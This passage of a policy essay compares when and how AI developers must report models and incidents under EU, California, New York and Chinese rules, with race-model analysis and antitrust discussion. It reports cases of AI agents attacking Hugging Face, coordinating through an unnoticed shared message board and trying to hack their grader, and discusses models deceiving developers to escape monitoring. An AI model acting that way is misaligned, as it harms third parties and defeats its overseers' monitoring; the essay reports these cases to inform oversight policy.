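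In the EU, the two-week period starts when the model meets the compute condition or when the provider learns that it will. At a steady pace, the example model would pass 10^25 FLOP on its fourth day of training, so the notice would be due by 18 December at the latest. It would probably be due earlier, because a company that has reserved machines for a run 30 times over the threshold knows the model will pass it. How much earlier is debatable, because managers can approve a plan in June and cancel it in September, and Article 52 itself doesn't define when a company "knows".

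The next EU deadline comes from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to finalise a safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can therefore receive a forecast of a dangerous capability before the company has built it.

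### Between training and release

From March to December, the EU code requires the company to keep testing the model but doesn't require it to report the results. Signatories run quick, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as a set amount of compute or a new group of users. They must complete a full risk assessment before release and send it to the AI Office in a "Model Report" when the model goes on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

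The AI Office might learn about the new model sooner through reports on an older one. Signatories update the report on their most capable released models at least every six months. Each update describes in general terms how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. But a signatory doesn't have to send the update if the released model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. A signatory that leaves its released model unchanged while it develops the new one could therefore tell the office nothing for the whole nine months.

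California is stricter about this period, at least on paper. By default, developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, but each developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The law doesn't define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the schedule. An assessment from March should reach the state by June on the default schedule, but on a six-month schedule it might not arrive until September, after the model has been in use for half a year.

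Employees can raise concerns before these dates. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter pointed to limits in Europe's whistleblower protections and urged the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

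### What California doesn't count as deployment

SB 53 counts a model as deployed once third parties can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Outside testers can therefore spend two months trying to make the model plan a cyberattack without the company having to publish a report on the model.

Until December, the company does not have to tell the public that the model exists, that its staff rely on it, that outsiders are testing it or that the testers have found something alarming. The report it publishes at release in December must say how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to say when training ended or when internal use began, so readers may not learn that the company had already used the model for seven months when outside testing started.

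The exclusion makes sense because, without it, a developer would have to publish its report before outsiders could test the model, so the report couldn't include their findings. Some developers might then not invite testers at all, to avoid publishing early.

It can be hard to decide what access is "primarily" for. If the October group were ten banks using the model to find weaknesses in their own software, that would look like ordinary use, and the public report would be due in October even though nobody else could buy the model. If the banks also sent the developer weekly notes on the model's mistakes, the developer could argue that the programme was mainly an evaluation. Developers also decide, in their own frameworks, when an updated model has changed enough to need a new report, so a model that improves in many small steps might rarely need one.

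Under the EU code, outsiders can also learn about a model from independent evaluators, but only after its release. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. The company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

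### How long models stay inside the company

Companies rarely publish the dates needed to measure internal use. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had trained Claude Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, but he didn't specify which version. Anthropic had released one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved one in October, so the gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the first, or six to nine months if he meant the second. This estimate covers only one model from 2024 and doesn't show how much of the gap Anthropic's staff spent using it.

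Evidence from 2026 is less exact but suggests that internal use can start quickly. In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training before using its most advanced new models for research on improving future models. The promise would change little if the company normally waited longer.

*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a case from the same year in which OpenAI trained models for months without noticing that they had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. A report due at release would have come too late to help prevent that attack.

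As progress speeds up, a gap of the same length can hide more. Suppose the gap is four months. If some measure of capability doubles every eight months, the company's internal model is about 1.4 times as capable on that measure as its released one. If the measure doubles every two months, the internal model is four times as capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that AI is speeding up the development of AI. The amount of code is a crude measure of progress, but the trend suggests that a fixed reporting delay will keep more from the public each year.

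### After an incident

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
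| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

California's 24-hour report goes to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, while the 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. Updates are optional in California, but the EU code requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

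The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the Hugging Face case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

Most of California's definition wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It includes stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and catastrophic harm only above 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could plausibly argue that such an attack didn't qualify. The EU code covers a model's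 whole life cycle, including the period before release, and it counts a serious cyberattack even if nobody is hurt, so a signatory would have five days to report the attack.

In California and the EU, the deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident. If OpenAI's models shared a message board for months without the company noticing, no deadline could have started. A developer that monitors its models poorly will therefore have less to report than a careful one. The EU code partly corrects for this by starting the deadline when a company reasonably suspects an incident, and by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media. California requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents but lets them choose the method.

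The public has to wait much longer than officials do. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The power-grid attack in the example would become public immediately because people would lose power. But if a model had deceived its developer on the same day without causing visible damage, the public might hear nothing for almost a year, and even then might not learn which company was involved.

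### Compliance in California's first year

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but outsiders can check compliance with only some of its deadlines. Anyone can check whether a developer published a transparency report by the time it released the model. This should be the easiest deadline to meet, because developers can include the required information in a longer document, such as the "system cards" many already published with new models. Large developers that make a material change to their safety frameworks must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can see when the new version appears, but may not know when the company began following it.

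Nobody outside the company and the state can tell whether the company sent a quarterly summary of internal risks on time, or whether it reported an incident on day 14 or day 40. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

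The law requires the state's first report in January to cover incidents, but not late filings or missing risk summaries. A separate annual report from the attorney general will cover what employees have disclosed, also in anonymised form. The public may still have no official count of missed deadlines when the law's first full year ends.

SB 53's penalties are also limited. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer faces no fine for missing the same 15-day deadline to report an incident.

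Enforcement began even more gently in Europe. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office couldn't enforce the AI Act's duties for these models in the first year after they took effect, and can't enforce them for existing models until August 2027. A developer that missed a deadline in that first year might have had to explain itself to the office, but couldn't be fined.

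### Should companies report during development?

People who want earlier reports argue that a model can do harm before it is released. METR made this argument in a January 2025 essay, which ARI cites. Thieves can steal the weights, and agents working inside the company can escape its controls or attack others, as OpenAI's did. A law that requires reports only at release doesn't cover these earlier risks, which arise while the developer is still learning what the model can do.

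Outsiders also can't respond to a danger they don't know about. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer pause certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the discovery and pause related work too, until they had adequate precautions. If the example company found in April that its model could help design a weapon, rivals would hear almost immediately under this scheme, but possibly not until December under SB 53. By then, they could have built the same capability without knowing the danger.

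Some proposals to slow AI development depend even more on early notice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that regulators moderate how soon companies develop models above a set level of capability. Regulators can't do that if they learn about a model only after it has been developed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the lag between building a capability and revealing it also makes restraint between rivals harder to sustain.

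The main objections concern trade secrets, unreliable results and rivals. The Commerce Department and California's legislators both accepted early reporting to officials but not early publication. The department called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential. The legislators exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from the public records law because publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

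Early test results can also mislead. A model halfway through training may fail a task that it will manage easily after further training or with better tools, so a reassuring result may soon mean little. An alarming result may come from a flawed test. The EU code seems to have been written with this problem in mind. It keeps tests during development light, requires the full assessment only before release, and specifies that companies' statements about future work are "subject to change". A government could require early results with the same warning, but competitors and investors who read a public version might ignore the warning.

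Rivals could also use early news to decide where to invest or how much testing to skip, which is the danger in the static race models. This is a serious objection to publishing reports but a weak one to confidential reports, because rivals never see them. Officials who receive a confidential report can respond to a dangerous model, but other developers still can't pause alongside the model's developer or check that this developer has kept a promise to slow down.

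Committee amendments to an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publicly disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds, according to the California Assembly. Under the final law, a careful reader may be able to infer this from a company's published framework and risk summaries, but only once the model is on sale.

### Evaluators inside companies and a waiting period

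Amodei's proposals would make reporting dates matter less by putting outsiders in the company throughout development. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. The arrangement is based on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

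The proposal addresses a weakness that earlier deadlines wouldn't fix. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points out that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but that Amodei conceded "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can look around the company may notice what a report leaves out. But if evaluators need the company's permission to publish, the public might learn no more than it does now.

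Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and proposed that the law require companies to give evaluators such access. The essay's outline for legislation has four other principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei added that September's White House accord had advocated similar steps. The six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and concentrates on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

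Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a company to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's waiting period could grow over time. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

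Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a far higher level once rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, whereas the proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months. The promise also covers only the period after training and only research on making future models more capable, so Anthropic could still use the new model for other work from the first day.

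To enforce a waiting period of 14 or 90 days, a regulator would also have to know when training ended. Neither SB 53 nor Article 52 makes companies report that date, though embedded evaluators could confirm it. California's default schedule would be too slow for a 14-day wait, because the model could spend more than two months helping to build its successor before the next risk summary reached the state. With a 90-day wait, the summary could arrive before that work began.

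## How detailed the reports are and who sees them

Lawmakers can limit what rivals learn by allowing reports to be less detailed, as well as by allowing them to come later. The EU mostly uses ranges and rounded figures, while California relies on summaries, redactions and anonymous totals. Both also keep their most sensitive reports confidential.

### Exact figures for the AI Office, bands for others

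Developers that follow the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice fill in a *Model Documentation Form* for each general-purpose model. They report several facts twice on the form, in detail for the AI Office and less precisely for national authorities, which may need them to check products that other companies have built on the model. Those companies ("downstream providers" on the form) receive even less information. The public sees none of this, but can read a separate summary of the training data.

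| Fact about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands | Nothing |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | One of four bands | Nothing | Nothing |
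| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing | One of three bands for each type |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing | Nothing |

A model with more parameters, or weights, usually costs more to train and run. The form sorts models by parameter count into bands with upper limits of 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and one trillion, plus a last band for anything larger. The band from 500 billion to one trillion gives a fairly good idea of a model's size because it covers only a factor of two, but the top band has no upper limit, so a model with 1.1 trillion parameters falls in the same band as one with 10 trillion.

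National authorities see only whether training took less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, or longer. They see compute only as a power of ten, so models trained with 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP look the same. The form's energy figure is less coarse, so a national official who knew which chips a company had used could probably estimate its compute more closely from that figure than from the rounded compute figure.

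Even the AI Office doesn't receive the exact figures automatically. It has to request them, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. Downstream providers should get their version without asking. A rival that wanted to sell a product using the model could be one of them. It would then learn the parameter band, how much text the model accepts at once and a description of the architecture in about 20 words, but nothing about compute or training time.

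### Public bands for training data

The AI Act makes every provider of a general-purpose model publish a summary of what it trained the model on, whether or not it signed the code of practice. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three size ranges.

| Type of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
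|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Under 1 billion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The Commission made these bands broad to protect trade secrets. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000. The Commission also doesn't ask for the mix of sources.

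The size bands are already too low to distinguish between frontier models. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found that the summaries for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all had the largest text band ticked. So did the summary for SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. A rival learns practically nothing from seeing a frontier model in this band, because it already expected the model to be there.

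Maynard thinks pressure will grow for narrower bands or an actual number, since the current bands don't distinguish a model trained on 12 trillion tokens from one trained on 50 trillion. A more precise figure would help regulators, but it would do less for the copyright holders whom the summary mainly serves, because a total doesn't show whether a company used their work. Rivals would probably learn more from it than copyright holders would.

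The template reveals more about where data came from. A provider that trained its model on the output of other general-purpose models must name those that are on the market. A developer can therefore find out whether a competitor has copied its model through distillation. The Commission considers this a benefit because it could make the market more transparent and competitive.

### What Google published about Gemini 3 Pro

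Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven later models. It follows the template's layout, but several entries are vaguer than the template requires.

| What the template asks for | What Google provided |
|---|---|
| Publication by the day the model goes on the EU market | A first version dated 2 July 2026, for a model released in November 2025 |
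| The latest date on which the company collected training data | A "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 |
| Names of, and links to, large public datasets | A description of the sectors they cover |
| The top 10% of scraped websites, by amount of content | A description of the sectors they cover |
| Names of marketed models that generated training data | The Gemini 3 family |

The summary reveals little about Google's lead. It contains no test results, and by July 2026 anyone could have been testing the model itself for at least seven months. Ten months passed between the cut-off and the release, which loosely limits how long Google could have used a finished model internally. But the cut-off may apply only to the initial training, and Google says it may update its models after that date.

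The most useful line for a rival is probably the one about the model's origins. Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of an earlier model and that every later model in the family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, is based on it. A rival could conclude that Google had produced months of new releases without starting again from scratch, but could not tell whether Google was also training a successor. In the summary, Google says it may use "internal models" to generate training data but doesn't indicate how good they are.

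Other leading developers have been no more forthcoming. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five summaries, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Their group, the AI Accountability Lab, now keeps a tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Gemini 3 Pro gets a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. The top grades go to small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

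The developers with the largest leads to protect publish the least about their training data. Secrecy towards rivals may not be the main reason, since open projects often release their data anyway and a precise list of sources could also invite copyright claims. Developers can now be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for poor summaries, so the summaries may become more specific.

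### How wide should a band be?

The EU's widest bands reveal almost nothing about the leading developers, and narrower ones would reveal more. The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how narrower bands could affect a race. In the earlier example, two teams with full enmity have capabilities between 0 and 2, and each knows only its own. Suppose a public report places each team in one of k equal bands before the teams choose their precautions.

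The two teams fall in the same band with probability 1/k. As with the threshold notice, the winner's safety then averages a third of the band's width, or 2/(3k), so the risk of disaster is 1 − 2/(3k).

| Number of bands | Width of each | Chance that both teams share one | Risk if they do | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no report) | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 33% |
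| 4 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1/10 | 14/15 | 9% |

Narrower bands reveal a close race less often, but make it more dangerous when they do. For the earlier pair, with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, using four bands instead of two raises the leader's risk from 60% to 85%, almost as high as when both know the exact gap.

The last column leaves out races between teams in different bands, which makes narrow bands look safer than they are. With ten bands, the teams are in neighbouring bands in 18% of races, and are then only 0.2 apart on average. If they knew their exact gap, the risk in those races would average 80%. Bands would leave them less certain of the gap, but they would still know it was small. As the bands shrink towards exact figures, the teams almost never share one, yet the overall risk approaches the 42% of the public-information case because the danger has moved to races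 between teams in neighbouring bands.

In this example, then, a regulator who thinks only about a one-off race should prefer wide bands or no public report, while one who hopes that companies will slow down together should prefer narrow bands. Suppose two companies have agreed to develop at half speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and each band covers six months of full-speed work. A company that starts to race just after entering a band can continue for six months before its report changes, even if reports appear instantly. By then it has a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, the same lead a six-month disclosure lag would have given it, so at worst a wide band is as bad for restraint as a late report.

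### Summaries and redactions in California

Under California's SB 53, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results instead of reporting in bands. The Legislature didn't define "summary" or require a test score, a compute figure or a comparison with the company's previous model.

Suppose a new model completes 70% of a company's cyberattack tests, up from 40% for its last model, and the company's published threshold for dangerous ability is 80%. The company could publish both scores, which would show rivals how quickly its models were improving. Or it could report only that the new model remained below the threshold, which is arguably also a summary of the result. Rivals would then learn only that the score was below 80%. The law encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice but doesn't require them to.

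A developer can also redact a document it has to publish, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction and keeps the full text for five years. The permitted grounds include protecting trade secrets, security and public safety, and complying with another law. Companies that file contracts with securities regulators have a similar option.

Even the label on a redaction can tell competitors something. If a company wrote that it had removed a trade secret about how it improved the model's ability to find software flaws, competitors would know that it had a method worth hiding. A developer can avoid this by writing a shorter summary that leaves the detail out. It doesn't have to describe or keep details that the law never required it to publish, so it will often have little reason to redact anything.

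No official has to approve a redaction, and the full text stays with the company. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit over a misleading report. But someone would first have to suspect that the redacted passage mattered, and they might have only the public description to judge from.

### How confidential reports get out

The confidential reports on internal use that California receives are also summaries, so state officials learn of a model before the public does but may not learn much more about it. EU officials can demand exact figures. Neither kind of report helps a rival unless officials publish information from it, someone leaks it, or officials visibly act on it.

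The abandoned US reporting scheme had the strictest secrecy rule. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department promised confidentiality under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to disclose information only if the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to a year. The rule probably still protects what companies told the department in the January 2024 survey.

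California's exemption from public-records requests also covers warnings from employees, but the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass these warnings and incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The sharing provision doesn't mention the summaries about internal use, which are probably the most valuable reports to a rival because they concern models that nobody outside the developer has seen.

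Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential. Sharing the information more widely can make it more useful for safety, but it also increases the number of people who could leak it.

Recent events show how much can become public when officials act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office made its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, soon confirmed the requests to the press but didn't name the companies that received them, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

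In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gave more details of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had judged as insufficient the documents the two companies volunteered, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the topics of the requests were security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Competitors could conclude that the office was dissatisfied, and might improve their own paperwork. They learned nothing new about how capable the models were, because the incidents were already public.

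A formal investigation could expose more, since a company accused of breaking the law usually has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that a draft EU procedure would give companies access to the file only through outside advisers. Lawyers could then use a rival's confidential figures to defend a developer, and the developer's engineers would not see the figures unless the lawyers shared them.

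### Anonymous totals

California plans to publish anonymous totals of incidents from these confidential files in its annual report. The state must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

Anonymity is hard to preserve when so few companies train frontier models. Suppose the state discloses that one model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, and any of five companies could have reported the incident. The public can't tell which of the five it was, but each company that reported nothing can rule itself out, leaving four candidates. If only two companies could have reported it, the one that didn't would know that the other had. Rivals therefore learn more than the public does from the same total, because they can subtract their own reports. SB 53 sets no minimum number of companies or incidents for a published figure, although the state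 could merge categories that contain only one or two.

### What competition law lets rivals share

Competition authorities have dealt with this subtraction problem for decades. Companies that swap recent figures on prices or output can use them to avoid competing, but industry statistics also have honest uses. In 1996 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published tests for surveys of prices and wages in health care, and companies in other industries came to rely on them too. The agencies would normally not challenge an exchange that met all of these conditions:

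- A third party, such as a trade association or a consultant, ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- The figures were aggregated enough that nobody could work out what a particular company had reported.

These tests no longer offer any guarantee. The Justice Department withdrew its "safety zones" for information exchanges in February 2023 (Baker McKenzie, 2024), and the FTC did the same that July. In December 2024, both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which covered information sharing (National Law Review, *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, 2025).

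The Justice Department and the FTC have since begun work on a replacement. They asked for public comments on 23 February 2026 (National Law Review, *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*, 2026), with a deadline of 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). Meanwhile, the antitrust statutes still apply, and companies have to judge the risk themselves. EU competition law also considers how old and how aggregated the data are, but sets no numerical thresholds.

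A state that publishes its own report doesn't have to pass these tests, but they are useful for judging its report. California's incident report would often fail them. It could include data from fewer than five companies, and the state might report a December incident in January, only weeks after it happened.

The age test also works less well for capabilities than for prices. A price from three months ago may be wrong today, and a competitor that relied on it could lose money. An old test result understates the developer's lead, especially when the field is moving fast, but it still shows the least that the developer's models can do now, because a developer rarely loses an ability it has demonstrated.

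A bigger difficulty is that data that pass all these tests are almost useless for checking a promise to slow down. Old, anonymous averages would show at most that some company had sped up months ago, and the others wouldn't know which one to respond to. Checking the promise requires recent data about named companies, which antitrust lawyers regard as the riskiest kind to exchange.

AI companies have therefore approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. A month earlier, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had questioned whether they were sincere in seeking more safety rules and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair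 Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Most antitrust experts on a panel convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts could accept safety as an excuse at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

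A disclosure law avoids much of this antitrust problem, because a company that publishes what the law requires isn't making an agreement with its rivals. The legal risk begins when companies use the reports to hold each other to a common pace of development. Embedded evaluators could keep rivals from learning each other's exact capabilities, but the companies would still be agreeing to limit what they produce. Without an exemption or clear guidance, few companies' lawyers would be comfortable with that.

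## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filing

Chinese officials can test a generative AI service before the public uses it, but they publish little more than its name and its owner. They run two procedures. Under rules from 2022, a company describes an algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办). Under rules from 2023, it submits a whole generative AI service for review. A chatbot normally needs both, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".

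### Filing an algorithm

The 2022 rules cover algorithms that recommend, rank, search for or generate content, and those that assign work, for example by matching couriers to orders. In January 2023, separate rules on synthetic content extended the filing duty to companies that offer generated text, speech or images, and to those that supply the technology, as the law firm Han Kun explains in its overview of Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

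The duty applies only if a service has "public opinion attributes" or can mobilise people. The CAC's definition includes chat rooms, short videos, live streams and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, another law firm, Guantao, advises companies to read the definition broadly, because officials could apply it to almost any information service for the public.

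A company must file within ten working days of launching the service. Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment of the algorithm and a text for publication. Officials check the company's identity before they consider the algorithm. The company must also publish a general explanation of the algorithm's principles, operation, uses and purpose.

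The CAC published its first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), with 30 algorithms and eight columns. This is the entry for the recommendation algorithm behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok:

| Field | Douyin's entry |
|---|---|
| Serial number | 17 |
| Algorithm name | Douyin personalised recommendation algorithm |
| Category | Personalised recommendation |
| Company | Beijing ByteDance Technology |
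| Products | Xigua Video, Douyin, Toutiao |
| Main use | Recommends posts, videos, goods and services from users' past clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes |
| Filing number | 网信算备110108823483902220017号 |
| Remarks | Blank |

A competitor could have guessed most of this by using the app. The entry omits how much weight the algorithm gives to a like or a comment, which would be much more useful to anyone trying to copy it. Of the 30 entries, 17 are for personalised recommendation and only two are for generating content.

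Synthetic-content algorithms soon took up far more of the registry. A single batch in August 2024 contained 487 of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. The consultancy Trivium China combined the public records for *Seeking the next DeepSeek* and counted 3,234 by April 2025.

### Filing a generative AI service

The second procedure comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 uses the same test of influence over the public but requires a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing.

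The article sets no separate launch deadline for this review, but in practice companies need to pass it before launch. Shanghai's 2024 instructions cover services "to be offered" to the public, according to Mok (2024) in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

According to Guangzhou's guide, the company describes the model's functions, workings and training data to officials at this stage. It also submits its security assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, test questions and list of blocked keywords. It provides two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filters and one without. By comparing the two, officials can see what the model produces unfiltered and how much the filters remove.

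The provincial cyberspace office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company has to revise its documents or adjust the model and try again. If it passes, the office sends the file to the CAC, which conducts its own review and technical assessment. A company that fails at this level has to start a new filing.

Apps that call someone else's filed model can instead register with the local cyberspace office, a lighter procedure that doesn't require a security assessment. Once registered, they may go online, according to *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), the Beijing cyberspace office's notice of 106 new registrations.

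| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service using a covered algorithm that can shape opinion or mobilise people | A public generative AI service with the same influence |
| Timing | Within ten working days after the service starts | Before launch, in practice |
| Main evidence | The company's self-assessment | Security assessment, training-data information, test questions and test accounts |
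| Reviewer | CAC | Provincial office, then CAC |
| Published | Algorithm, company, product, use and number | Model, company, location, filing number and date |

The generative AI entries are even shorter than Douyin's. When the CAC first released them in April 2024, they listed a model name, filing entity, territory and number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. Trivium China's dataset also includes an approval date. The number combines a province, a name and a date. For example, "Beijing-MathGPT-20231016" is the number for MathGPT, a mathematics model from the education company TAL.

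### From launch to publication

Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, according to a timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after officials approved it (Fan 2023, *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*). The gap of about five months is a poor measure of review time because the rules took effect only two weeks before the approval.

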